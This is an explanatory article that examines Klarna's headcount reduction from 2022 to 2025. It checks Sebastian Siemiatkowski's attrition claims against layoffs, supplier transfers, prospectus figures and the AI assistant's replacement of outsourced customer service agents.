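# Sebastian Siemiatkowski on shrinking Klarna's workforce through attrition rather than layoffs

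## Klarna's workforce before 2024: the layoffs of 2022 and the hiring freeze of 2023

Klarna is a Swedish payments company and bank, best known for "buy now, pay later", in which a shopper takes the goods at once and pays Klarna afterwards, in one sum or in instalments, while the shop pays Klarna a fee. Sebastian Siemiatkowski founded the company in Stockholm in 2005 with Niklas Adalberth and Victor Jacobsson, and he is still its chief executive. Its shares have traded in New York since September 2025. During 2024 Siemiatkowski said repeatedly that artificial intelligence would let Klarna run with far fewer employees, eventually perhaps 2,000, and that the company would shrink by not replacing people who left. Published figures for the starting headcount range from about 4,500 to more than 7,000, and the size of the reduction depends on which one is used.

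Headcount means the number of people Klarna itself employs, so it excludes call-centre agents who answer Klarna's customers but are employed by a supplier. A layoff is a dismissal made to reduce staff. Natural attrition is the fall in staff when people leave by choice and nobody replaces them. Its speed depends on the attrition rate, the share of employees who leave in a year. In IBTimes UK's *'We Stopped Hiring!'*, Siemiatkowski puts Klarna's rate at about 20%, reasoning that people stay about five years. At 20%, a company of 1,000 that hires nobody shrinks to 800 after one year and 640 after two. Klarna's hiring freeze is its policy since autumn 2023 of not recruiting, at first with an exception for engineers.

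In 2023, Klarna also reduced its headcount by moving a whole team to a supplier, which then employed the same people to do the same work. This was neither attrition nor an ordinary layoff, and later reports mostly leave out its scale.

### The layoffs of May 2022

Klarna hired between 1,000 and 1,500 people a year from 2019 to 2022, its spokesperson John Craske told TechCrunch, as reported by Outsource Accelerator. In June 2021 investors valued the company at $45.6 billion, and Siemiatkowski spent part of their money on expansion in the United States. On 4 May 2022 Klarna announced a new development centre in Lisbon and said it meant to hire another 500 people, although it had begun to stop hiring in some departments in March. It stopped hiring altogether in early May.

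Most of what is known about the following weeks comes from *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna* (2022), an article based on conversations with more than 30 current and former employees and published in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. On the morning of Monday 23 May, a mandatory meeting appeared in the calendars of all of Klarna's roughly 7,500 employees, disappeared a few minutes later, and reappeared after two hours. At 4 p.m. Swedish time, Siemiatkowski announced layoffs in a pre-recorded video but didn't say how many people would lose their jobs. Most employees learned from a TechCrunch article published during the call that Klarna would lay off 10% of staff, or about 700 people. Mathews (2022) gave the same figures the next day in *Klarna layoffs signal trouble ahead for unicorns*.

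In the United States, affected employees joined a scripted video call that lasted two or three minutes and allowed no questions. They then met the personnel department and lost access to Klarna's systems that day. Staff in Europe had to wait overnight. From Tuesday morning, those on the list received a private calendar invitation titled "Meeting regarding your role at Klarna", and the rest worked out that they were safe when none came. Line managers knew little more than their teams. One spent a day trying to get people off the list, failed, and then lost their own job.

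Klarna offered its Swedish employees a package to leave instead of formally dismissing them. Those with less than three years at the company were offered three months' pay, those with more were offered five, and they had ten days to decide. Leaders in one department told staff that this was not a layoff and that Klarna was only inviting people to go. At a staff meeting on the Wednesday, the company's top managers said that the standard Swedish procedure would have cost less, but that it would have meant about six months of uncertainty and a selection by length of service, and they preferred to be quick. The offer was legally different from a layoff, but it is hard to see a difference for the headcount, since Klarna picked the people who were to go and turned down employees who asked for the package without being on the list.

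People who had lost their jobs compiled a spreadsheet of contact details for recruiters. Commenters under a post by Siemiatkowski took the list as proof that management had handled the layoffs badly. According to Sifted, one told him that he saw staff as "nothing but numbers".

Siemiatkowski gave economic reasons for the layoffs at the time. ITPro's *Klarna to cut 10% of its workforce due to "market restraints"* quotes him as saying in the video that Klarna had set its goals for 2022 in "a very different world than the one we have today". He named inflation and shifting consumer sentiment among the causes, according to Payments Dive. Two years later, in an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, he said Klarna had to shrink because of "a change in investor sentiment". Klarna's valuation did fall sharply, to $6.7 billion when it raised new capital in July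 2022, about 85% below the peak. It ended the year with a loss of 10.4 billion kronor, then about $1 billion and the largest in its history.

In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had cut around 800 people in 2022, a hundred more than reported in May, probably because of a second round of cuts. He had told Bloomberg in August that the company was done with job cuts, but it laid off just under 100 more people in September, according to Axios (2022). This round also took the form of buyouts, all in the chief operating officer's part of the business. Klarna was already planning to shrink before anyone there could have given a chatbot as the reason. A manager in an internal engineering unit told staff that week to expect a company with less focus on growth and fewer employees by the end of the year, according to The Irish Times' *Klarna plans more cost cuts after losses mount*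 (2022).

The dates also show that AI did not take these jobs. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after both rounds, and Klarna's partnership with OpenAI began in 2023. Siemiatkowski was right to tell CBS News that the layoffs and the AI were "two totally separate things that have been conflated". The confusion has persisted, and Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says that Klarna laid off around 700 people in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". This may be partly because Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, about the same number as were laid off in 2022.

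Siemiatkowski also said that none of the people who left in 2022 were customer service agents, which is harder to check. Klarna employed such agents in 2022, and most were still on its payroll in August 2023, so the claim is not trivially true, although in 2024 he described the company as having employed none. For now the claim rests on his word, since the employees' accounts of May 2022 neither confirm nor contradict it. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by one department's leaders that product teams had lost fewer people than the administrative side.

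### Teams that moved to suppliers in 2023

In August 2023 Klarna told 250 customer service employees in Sweden and Germany that they could move to Foundever, a large American call-centre company, on the same terms as their existing contracts. A spokesperson told Sifted that the old roles of anyone who declined would no longer exist. Klarna said at the time that it had no plans to transfer staff in other markets.

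Klarna had such plans within about three months. That autumn, Payments Dive reported that the company was moving about 500 jobs in ten countries, mostly in customer service and case handling, to Foundever and the consulting firm Accenture. The employees were to keep their roles, salaries and teams. The ten countries include Sweden and Germany, so the 500 jobs may include the earlier 250, and the total is between 500 and 750.

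Klarna described part of this more bluntly in a formal notice required by American law. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Notice for Klarna, Inc* (Town, 2023), a letter to the Ohio authorities, lists 102 employees who "will be involuntarily separated" around 23 December 2023. They worked in customer service, partner operations, fraud prevention and anti-money laundering. Klarna calls these "planned layoffs" in the letter and says it expects the supplier to offer these people jobs.

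Klarna's full-time headcount fell by 1,175, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 4,352 at the end of 2023, according to Banking Dive's summary of the prospectus for the company's American share offering. If all these transfers took effect by the end of December, they account for between two fifths and two thirds of the fall. The remaining fall of 425 to 675 people is well below the roughly 1,100 that a 20% attrition rate would produce in a year without hiring, which fits a company that was still recruiting for most of 2023.

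Klarna's explanations for the fall in headcount in 2023 are hard to reconcile. Its prospectus, filed in March 2025, attributed the falls in both 2023 and 2024 to a strategic decision to cut headcount and gain efficiency "by leveraging AI in our business". In February 2024, however, a spokesperson had said that AI did not directly explain the 2023 fall, though it was by then affecting recruitment (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). The spokesperson's account fits the transfers much better.

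### The hiring freeze

Siemiatkowski made the freeze public in an interview with the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, at the start of December 2023. "We're not currently hiring at all, apart from engineers," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (2023). He said that tools like ChatGPT let people work much faster, so Klarna needed fewer of them to do the same work. The company planned no layoffs and would shrink by not replacing people who left.

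He presented this as a trial. According to Vice, he said, "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out." The coverage of the interview mentions no target for the size of the company. Nearly three months later, Klarna's spokesperson gave Hogg a milder version, saying that Klarna was growing and that AI allowed it to grow without adding staff as quickly as before.

Klarna's willingness to bet on AI came from an early relationship with OpenAI. Siemiatkowski told Fortune's *Term Sheet* newsletter in February 2024 that he had been inspired by a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had told Altman he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". The relationship let Klarna test the technology very early. Siemiatkowski said it had taken some time, but the company was now seeing "a very concrete impact".

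The exact start of the freeze is unclear. In the CBS News interview, which followed the launch of the AI assistant in February 2024, Siemiatkowski said in one answer that Klarna had stopped hiring "in the last six months", which points to September 2023, and in the next that it had stopped recruiting in October. In December 2024 he told Bloomberg that hiring had stopped a year earlier. The month matters because Klarna was moving hundreds of people to Foundever and Accenture during the same period. He has said Klarna had 4,500 employees when hiring stopped, which fits the end of 2023, when most of the transfers were done, better than September.

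The freeze never stopped recruitment entirely. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski said "we stopped hiring" without mentioning any exceptions, but Klarna's jobs page listed more than 50 openings at the time. Craske told TechCrunch that the company was no longer recruiting to expand and was "only backfilling some essential roles, predominantly engineering". This was still a drastic change for a company that used to hire a thousand or more people a year, and it was enough for attrition to shrink the workforce.

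### Four starting figures

The table lists the possible starting figures for measuring the decline in Klarna's workforce. For each, it gives the decline to the end of 2024, when Klarna had 3,422 full-time employees, according to its prospectus.

| Starting figure | Date | Source | Fall by end of 2024 | Included besides attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 to 7,500 | May 2022 | Payments Dive; The Pragmatic Engineer | 51 to 54% | Layoffs of 2022, transfers of 2023 |
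| 5,527 | End of 2022 | Prospectus, in Banking Dive | 38% | Transfers of 2023 |
| About 5,000 | Second half of 2023 | Payments Dive | 32% | Some of the transfers, probably |
| About 4,500 | Late 2023 | Siemiatkowski, in IBTimes UK | 24% | Few transfers, if any |

A count of Klarna's workforce reduction that starts before May 2022 includes about 800 people whose jobs Klarna cut for reasons unrelated to AI. A count that starts in 2023 excludes them, but it may still include several hundred people whose jobs continued at a supplier. The late-2023 headcount is the fairest starting point for testing Siemiatkowski's claim about natural attrition, and it also gives the smallest decline.

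The top row is the least certain. The higher number comes from Klarna's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, which had 7,539 members on the day of the layoffs and may have included people who were not employees. The lower one is a round figure from the press. Both are hard to reconcile with the 5,527 at the end of the year, and Statista's *Klarna number of employees worldwide from 2011 to 2022* notes that its sources leave a similar mismatch unexplained. Attrition could explain most of the gap. If Klarna started with 7,000 employees, laid off 800, and then lost people at 20% a year for seven months without replacing them, about 5,480 would remain. This is only an estimate, using a rate that Siemiatkowski stated two years later, but it suggests that Klarna was already shrinking through attrition in 2022, without help from AI.

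Payments Dive gave 5,000 as the headcount that would result from the autumn transfers, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 4,352 at the end of December. If 5,000 was instead the count before the transfers, subtracting 500 gives the 4,500 that Siemiatkowski remembers. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, later called 5,000 the company's "peak", although Klarna had employed about 2,000 more people in the spring of 2022.

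Reports that start from the end of 2022 omit something different. Payment Expert's *Klarna questioned on use of AI to cut down workforce* described a fall from over 5,500 employees to around 3,000 in 2025 and repeated Siemiatkowski's explanation of halted hiring, natural attrition and AI. That explanation leaves out the people who went to Foundever and Accenture, who are also part of the fall.

Klarna's headcount fell by 930 in 2024, the first full year of the freeze, according to the prospectus. The figures in Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* (2026) overstate the drop as 2,123 because they put the workforce at 5,545 on 31 December 2023, nearly 1,200 more than the prospectus does. The higher number looks like an average for the year.

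## What Siemiatkowski said in 2024 about headcount and pay

Siemiatkowski's account changed little during 2024. He said that Klarna would not replace people who left, that about a fifth of its staff left every year anyway, and that those who stayed would earn more. In August he gave 2,000 employees as a goal, without a date. The 3,500 he cited in December was Klarna's headcount at the time.

### The statements from February to December

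In the CBS News interview, after Klarna launched its customer service chatbot in February, he said the company was shrinking "not by layoffs, but by natural attrition". He named no target. Klarna had roughly 4,000 employees according to CBS and 4,200 according to Hogg. His assurance about layoffs was narrow, since he said only that the chatbot would cause none "in the short-term", and it was taking over work that Klarna bought from suppliers. He also spoke of an ambition "to invest more per employee" and to see compensation rise "as we become a higher-revenue company". At this stage he tied higher pay to growth and didn't mention savings from a smaller workforce.

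Siemiatkowski gave the headcount target in interviews with Reuters, the *Financial Times* and the BBC on 27 August, when Klarna published its half-year results. *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (Mukherjee, 2024) quotes him telling Reuters that Klarna had "about 5,000 active positions" a year earlier and was "now down to about 3,800". Klarna would recruit only engineers "for a significant time", and its headcount could eventually fall to 2,000.

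He was vaguer with the *Financial Times*. "Internally, we speak directionally about 2,000," he said, and he didn't want to set "a specific deadline", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Klarna Aims To Halve Workforce With AI-Driven Gains* (2024). A spokesperson gave the same figure for "the coming years" and said the reductions would be even across Klarna's sites, according to LBC's *Klarna plans to nearly halve workforce as AI replaces human jobs* (2024). Even reductions are an odd thing to promise when people leave by their own choice, because Klarna can't decide which office they leave from, though it can decide where to replace them.

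At the 20% annual attrition rate Siemiatkowski gave, and with no hiring, Klarna would shrink from 3,800 employees to 3,040 after one year, 2,432 after two and 1,946 after three, reaching 2,000 in the summer of 2027. In 2026 he gave a later date, 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

On 12 December he told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen 22% in a year, to 3,500 (Bloomberg, *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI*, 2024). The starting figure was 4,500, according to Burleigh (*Klarna's CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*, 2025). This fall of 1,000 largely overlaps with the fall of 1,200 he had reported in August, so adding them would count many departures twice. Klarna shrank by about 300 people between the two interviews.

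In the same interview he repeated his estimate that 20% of staff leave each year, as ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive* reported. He had also given it on BBC radio in August, saying that people left "just to go and work elsewhere", according to Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff*.

### The promise of higher pay

By August, Siemiatkowski was linking pay to the smaller workforce. Tech.co quotes his message to employees as "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual". He said those "currently deep-diving and learning AI" would gain most. Klarna told Reuters that it expected to pay significantly more per person.

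In December he presented the promise as the reason his staff were cooperating. Burleigh quotes him as saying that total salary cost would shrink, but employees would see part of the gain "in your paycheck". He said they were "rallying" to use AI because it directly affected their cash pay and equity. He told Bloomberg that Klarna would pass on some of the gains by "increasing the pace" at which salaries rose. Shibu (2024), in *Klarna Is Replacing Workers With AI*, reported this plan as already under way, writing that the remaining employees were seeing more frequent increases.

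Employees who find a way to automate part of their team's work would normally have reason to keep quiet about it, because dismissals might follow. If the company dismisses nobody and shares the savings, speaking up is less risky and may earn them something. Siemiatkowski's own account is the only evidence of whether employees saw the offer that way.

The offer was also easy for Klarna to meet. If headcount falls from 4,500 to 3,500, the average cost per employee can rise by as much as 28% without increasing the total. If headcount falls from 3,800 to 2,000, the limit is 90%. Any increase below these limits would satisfy "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual", and Siemiatkowski did not say what share of the savings employees would get.

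Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a company has 100 employees, half paid 40,000 and half paid 80,000, for an average of 60,000. If 20 of the lower-paid employees leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 65,000 and the total wage bill falls, although no remaining salary has changed. Klarna moved hundreds of customer service jobs to suppliers in 2023 and then recruited mainly engineers, who tend to earn more, so its average pay probably rose partly for this reason. Later figures, such as the increase of nearly 60% in average pay that *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* (Shibu, 2025) reported, may therefore partly reflect the change in staff rather than raises.

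Raising pay as promised should have slowed Klarna's progress toward 2,000 employees, because natural attrition depends on people finding better jobs elsewhere and higher pay gives them a reason to stay. But Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that Klarna's reputation in AI probably made its workers more attractive to other employers, which would have made it easier for them to leave.

### Whether 20% a year is enough

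Attrition of 20% doesn't fully account for the drop in the August figures. If 20% of 5,000 people leave and the company hires nobody, 4,000 remain, but Klarna had 3,800. The gap is at least 200, because Klarna was still recruiting engineers and each hire required another departure to reach the same total. It would be larger at a lower attrition rate. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski put the rate at 15 to 20%, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*, and at 15% only 750 of the 1,200 departures would have been natural attrition.

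The table makes the same comparison for his December figures and for the year-end figures in Klarna's prospectus, which Payments Dive reported.

| Figures | Start | End | Fall | Expected end at 20% | Expected end at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemiatkowski in August (12 months) | 5,000 | 3,800 | 24% | 4,000 | 4,250 |
| Siemiatkowski in December (12 months) | 4,500 | 3,500 | 22% | 3,600 | 3,825 |
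| Prospectus (calendar year 2024) | 4,352 | 3,422 | 21% | 3,482 | 3,699 |

At 20%, the gap shrinks from 200 people to 100 and then to 60. Rounding is enough to explain the gap of 60, because Siemiatkowski derived his 20% from a round figure for how long people stay, not from a count of leavers. A true rate between 21 and 22% would account for the whole fall in 2024, though some replacement hiring would push the required rate up a little. So his explanation works for calendar 2024 if the rate was at or slightly above the top of the range he later gave.

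The larger gap in the August figures seems to come from the last months of 2023. The prospectus lists 4,352 employees at the end of December. Eight months of attrition at 20% a year would reduce that to about 3,750, close to the 3,800 he reported. But Klarna would have had to lose about 650 people in four months to reach the December figure from 5,000 in late August 2023. Attrition at the same rate would account for about 360 of those departures, leaving nearly 300 unexplained.

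During this period, Klarna was moving about 500 jobs to Foundever and Accenture. Those transfers are the best-documented explanation for the gap. They exceed it by about 200, perhaps because Klarna was still hiring engineers, some of the transfers fell outside these four months, or the 5,000 figure is rounded.

Dismissals are harder to separate from the transfers. For example, Klarna's letter to the Ohio authorities listed 102 "planned layoffs", but Klarna expected the supplier to offer those people jobs. The coverage of the August and December interviews contains no evidence of other dismissals during the period.

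A higher leaving rate is also possible, especially if Klarna was encouraging people to leave. The company told Hogg that it was not, and that it had not restricted promotions, stopped pay rises or put more staff on performance improvement plans, which are formal warnings that often end in a departure. The denial is consistent with the 2024 figures, which can be explained without an unusual number of departures, but it is still only the company's account.

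Klarna also sold its online checkout business, Klarna Checkout, in 2024. Fintech Takes put the gain at $171 million. Any staff who moved with the business would have reduced Klarna's headcount without counting as natural attrition. There is no figure for how many did, but given the 2024 numbers, it was probably not a large group.

The transfers make some of the statements about attrition look too strong. Mukherjee reported that Siemiatkowski said in August that "almost all" of the reduction had come from attrition. If the 5,000 included the roughly 500 people whose jobs moved to suppliers, they made up about two fifths of the fall. LBC wrote that "none of the reductions" had come through redundancies, the British term for layoffs, which seems to conflict with the Ohio letter. In December, Bloomberg reported that he attributed the fall "mostly" to attrition, a weaker claim, although the case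 for attrition was stronger for the period it covered. Both "almost all" and "mostly" are the reporters' paraphrases, so the difference in wording may not be his.

### How the press put it

Many headlines described jobs that Klarna would leave unfilled as job cuts. Startups Magazine titled its report on the August announcement *Klarna axes thousands of jobs as AI replaces employees*, and the headline of International Business Times UK's *Our Chatbots Perform The Tasks Of 700 People* said Klarna was about to "axe 2,000 jobs". Windows Central wrote of "massive layoffs". The *Financial Times* article said that Klarna had "plans to axe almost half of its staff" but, a few sentences later, that the company was using natural attrition rather than layoffs.

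Readers could easily miss the later sentence. The Slashdot extract includes both sentences, yet one commenter there wrote that Klarna had "already laid off 25% of their staff" and another that the company was already doing massive rounds of layoffs. The second commenter may have been thinking of 2022, when Klarna laid off about 800 people.

Business Insider corrected Wee's article, *Klarna only needs half its staff*, on 28 August. The correction note says the new version gives "a more exact headcount change" and specifies why Klarna lost staff. The corrected text puts the loss at about 24% in a year and quotes a Klarna spokesman, Joel Hedin, who called it "natural attrition". The correction improved the article, but the explanation came from Klarna. The article attributes the 24% to the company's annual report, and the fall from 5,000 to 3,800 is also 24%. On either basis, the period includes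 the autumn of 2023, when attrition only partly explained the reduction.

RetailWire's *Klarna Froze Hiring Nearly a Year Ago Thanks to AI* (2024) mistakenly reported in December that Klarna had "lost about 3,500 workers" through attrition. About 3,500 workers remained, and Klarna had lost about 1,000 over the year.

Some outlets were more careful. Personnel Today, a British magazine for personnel managers, wrote that Klarna was using attrition "in the first instance", which leaves open what it might do later. That was fair, since Hogg understood only that Klarna had no current plans to speed up departures with layoffs. Silicon UK's *Klarna Says AI Chatbots Helped Remove 1,200 Positions* accepted the company's statement that it had laid nobody off, but noted that 1,200 unfilled positions still matter for the job market.

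This last point best justifies the harsher headlines, because attrition protects Klarna's current employees but not the people it would otherwise have hired. Siemiatkowski did not deny that AI would hurt some workers. He told the BBC, in an article The Financial Gazette reprinted as *Klarna*, that it was "too simplistic" to say that new jobs would appear, and that becoming an influencer was hard for a 55-year-old. He wanted governments to consider how to support those affected.

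### Workload, vacancies and the part played by AI

The BBC article also said that when a company doesn't replace people who leave, those who stay typically end up with more work. Siemiatkowski replied that AI would be doing that work. The article made its point about hiring freezes in general and included no account from anyone at Klarna, so it doesn't show that workloads there had grown. There is little evidence for Siemiatkowski's reply either. The closest is the claim, reported by Wee, that Klarna's marketing team had become more productive at half its size of the year before.

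Losing 20% of its people a year would not halve the marketing team in one year, so the marketers must have left unusually fast or moved to other teams. People don't necessarily resign from the departments where AI saves the most work, so unless a company moves staff around, some teams will end up short of people while others still have too many.

Another objection is that Klarna had not really stopped hiring. Its jobs page listed more than 50 openings in December 2024, which contradicts "we stopped hiring" taken literally. But Klarna said it was mainly replacing engineers, which agrees with what Siemiatkowski had told Reuters in August. At a 20% attrition rate, a company of 4,500 loses about 900 people in a year, and 50 replacements would cover only about one in eighteen of them. A jobs page shows only one day's openings, so hiring over the whole year may have been several times higher, but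 headcount could not have fallen by 930 in 2024 if Klarna had been replacing most of the people who left.

It is much harder to tell how much AI contributed to these changes. A hiring freeze shrinks a company at the same speed whether or not its AI tools work, so the falling headcount is not evidence that AI was replacing anyone. Klarna's better evidence was its revenue per employee. The company announced in August that this had risen 73% in a year, from 4 million to 7 million kronor, and credited AI with making each employee more efficient.

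Much of that increase came from the smaller headcount. Revenue grew by 27% in the first half of 2024. If it grew at about the same rate over the twelve months that Klarna used, growth alone would have raised revenue per employee by about 27%, and the rest would have come from having fewer employees. Some of the people who left were doing the same work for Foundever or Accenture, whose staff don't count in the ratio.

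Hogg gave other reasons why AI's contribution "may be overstated". Falling interest rates were helping Klarna, and many technology companies were reporting higher revenue per employee after shedding people they had hired too freely during the pandemic. Klarna fits this description well. Mukherjee noted that when its valuation peaked in 2021, it had about 7,000 employees and much less revenue, which suggests it could have managed with fewer people even without chatbots.

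Hogg also warned that Siemiatkowski was making all his public comments with the coming share listing in mind. The Financial Gazette carried a similar suspicion from the BBC that a reputation for AI might make the shares more appealing to investors. This possible motive is a reason to prefer the prospectus figures to those from interviews, though it doesn't make his claims false. In May 2025, PYMNTS reported, Siemiatkowski conceded that the fall in headcount was not solely the result of Klarna's investments in AI and pointed to the decision to stop hiring.

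## The outsourced customer service agents who were not in the headcount

The number 700, which press reports on Klarna's shrinking workforce often mention, comes from the company's claim in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Klarna bought customer service from outside suppliers, so these agents were not its employees. When it needs fewer agents, its payments to suppliers fall but its headcount stays the same.

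Klarna spokeswoman Filippa Bolz said in a statement to Gizmodo (*Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*) that the company used four or five large international suppliers. Together they had more than 650,000 employees and served thousands of other companies. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna normally needed 3,000 agents. Klarna then had about 4,000 employees of its own, so roughly three in seven people working for it were outside the headcount.

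"They're outsourced — they are not employees," Siemiatkowski said of the customer service agents. Some of them had probably been employees until recently, since Klarna had moved hundreds of customer service jobs to suppliers in 2023.

### The work of 700 agents

Klarna (2024) announced on 27 February that the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Chum (2026) reports in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that the assistant could also carry out requests, such as arranging a refund or changing a repayment plan.

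The 700 is a full-time equivalent, meaning the number of full-time workers the work would take. Gizmodo noted that Siemiatkowski hadn't explained the calculation, but the published figures allow a rough check. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 agents gives each about 3,300 a month, or around 20 an hour. An agent who spent 11 minutes on each and took them one at a time would finish five or six an hour, so the figure is right only if agents handled about four chats at once. Siemiatkowski said in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast interview, that agents often had several chats open and that this was why customers waited so long for answers.

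So the figure of 700 is believable. The fall from 11 minutes to 2 is mostly a shorter wait for the customer, and it is weak evidence of how much labour Klarna saved.

The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but less than a quarter of the agents' work, according to Klarna's figures. The conversations left to people were probably longer, and some agents must have been doing other work. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital, for instance, that disputes between a shopper and a shop took many emails and a lot of evidence.

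### A drop of 700 or of nearly 1,000

Siemiatkowski gave CBS News two different figures for the reduction. He said Klarna needed "the equivalent of 700 fewer full-time agents", then immediately said the need had gone from 3,000 to "a little more than 2,000", a drop of nearly 1,000.

The most likely explanation is loose rounding, since 3,000 minus 700 is 2,300. Chum gives exactly 2,300 as the number of agents after the launch, though that figure may have been calculated by subtraction rather than counted.

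The difference could also be real. Klarna had already given its agents an AI tool that helped them work faster, and fewer repeat inquiries would have meant fewer chats for everyone. If the 700 covers only conversations the assistant handled itself, the total need for agents could have fallen further. But Siemiatkowski presented both figures as the result of the same launch, so this explanation is weaker.

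### Where the $40 million came from

Klarna estimated that the assistant would improve its profit by $40 million in 2024. Siemiatkowski explained to CBS News that this was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its customer service suppliers that year and the much smaller amount it now expected to spend. None of it came from the wages of Klarna's own employees, so it was separate from the "total labor cost" that he later promised would shrink while pay per person rose.

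The saving is about $57,000 per agent if divided among 700 agents, or $40,000 if divided among 1,000. Either figure would be what Klarna paid a supplier for a year of one agent's work, which has to cover the supplier's overheads and profit as well as the agent's pay.

It is difficult to confirm the saving from Klarna's accounts without seeing the budget it is measured against. According to Fintech Takes' reading of the prospectus, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell by $37 million, from $240 million in 2023 to $203 million in 2024. That drop is close to the saving, but the same costs had fallen by $47 million the year before, when there was no assistant. The assistant could account for nearly all of the 2024 drop if Klarna had budgeted for flat spending, but its share would be smaller if Klarna had budgeted for another large decrease.

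### What each event did to the headcount

| Event | Klarna's headcount | Outsourced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs of 2022 | Down by about 800 | No known change |
| Transfers to suppliers, 2023 | Down by 500 to 750 | Up by somewhat less, since some of the jobs were not in customer service |
| Launch of the AI assistant, 2024 | No change | Down by about 700 |
| Employees leaving without being replaced, 2024 | Down by 930 | No change |

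The AI assistant therefore can't explain any of the fall from 5,000 to 3,800 employees that Siemiatkowski reported in August 2024. It also can't directly explain the 73% rise in revenue per employee, since that ratio leaves out outsourced agents.

AI may be indirectly linked to the fall in headcount through the 2023 transfers. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna’s Quiet Second Leg* describes the assistant as the second stage of a plan that began when Klarna moved 750 jobs "offshore". "Offshore" is doubtful, because Klarna had told Payments Dive that the people in the larger transfer would keep their roles and teams. The jobs changed employer but not necessarily country. Still, the agents Klarna no longer needed in early 2024 may have included some of the people who moved to Foundever in late 2023. If so, AI took over work that Klarna's own employees had been doing a few months earlier. But the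 headcount had already fallen when they changed employer, and it would have fallen by the same amount if the assistant had never worked.

### How agents became employees in the reports

Klarna contributed to the confusion. In his August 2024 letter to shareholders, quoted by Finextra, Siemiatkowski wrote that the assistant "now performs the work of 700 employees". This is defensible, because the agents were employees of outsourcing firms. But Finextra reported in its next paragraph that Klarna's staff had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800, and a reader would naturally assume that the 700 were among the 1,200 who had left.

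The same thing had happened in February, when Hogg wrote that the news would worry "perhaps some of Klarna's 4,200 employees", without mentioning that the agents worked for other companies. Hogg did note in his August article that Klarna outsources customer service.

Two coincidences made the groups even easier to mix up. The layoffs of 2022 had affected about as many people, and Klarna had to tell Gizmodo that the assistant was "in no way connected" to them. Also, 2,000 was both roughly the number of agents Klarna still needed and Siemiatkowski's goal for the headcount. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* confused the groups in the other direction, writing that Klarna had suggested in 2024 that AI could halve its customer service staff, when the suggestion was about the whole company's employees.

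Later coverage has repeated the mistake. In November 2025, CX Dive wrote that Klarna had "laid off customer service representatives with institutional knowledge", but the closest actual event was the 2023 transfers. Computer Weekly described AI as taking on the work of employees who had left Klarna, but measured this by the output of the AI assistant, which had replaced work by outsourced agents. Chum's August 2026 headline translates as "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but the article describes a reduction in outside agents from 3,000 to 2,300.

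### What happened to the suppliers' workers

Siemiatkowski's promise to shrink through attrition rather than layoffs covered only Klarna's employees. Klarna could stop paying for 700 outsourced agents without dismissing anyone, and the outsourcing companies would decide whether those agents kept their jobs.

Klarna says the outsourced agents moved to other work. Bolz told Gizmodo that when a client needs less support, the agents "are assigned to new tasks at another company". Siemiatkowski was more careful with Sequoia Capital, saying that nobody had lost their job "as far as I know, at least". By 2026 he had dropped that qualification, saying in a podcast interview reported by CX Dive that the agents "just shifted" to other work and that "nobody lost their job".

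This is plausible, since 700 people are about 0.1% of the suppliers' combined workforce. But reassignment depends on another client needing the same languages in the same place, and a supplier could also have let contracts run out or hired fewer people afterwards. Gizmodo wrote in 2024 that the effect at the suppliers "remains to be seen", and there still seems to be no public account from the suppliers, their workers or a trade union that shows what happened to the agents.

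Shares in Teleperformance, a French company and the largest employer of call-centre agents, fell to a seven-year low after Klarna's announcement, according to CX Today's *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears*. Teleperformance replied that its current business did not support these fears about AI. The fall, which is sometimes cited as evidence, shows what investors expected AI to do to call centres but not whether Klarna's former agents found other work.

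### The return to human service in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Fortune (2025) reported this as an admission that Klarna had gone too far with AI. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that he did concede that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality".

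The new agents were to work remotely and flexibly, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). Klarna recruits them from its own customers. In the 2026 podcast, he compared them to people who drive for Uber for a while to earn extra money, and said that customer satisfaction with them was "through the roof".

He denied that any of this was a retreat from AI. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he said that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving the assistant more work while hiring people for the more demanding conversations it had previously outsourced. His earlier statements partly support him. He had told CBS News in 2024 that people should still be able to speak to a human, and he had told Sequoia Capital that there was "no chance" of human agents disappearing soon. The change in 2025 was mainly in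 which humans would answer. March reports his complaint that the outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates", so at least part of the quality problem came from the cheap human service Klarna had been buying.

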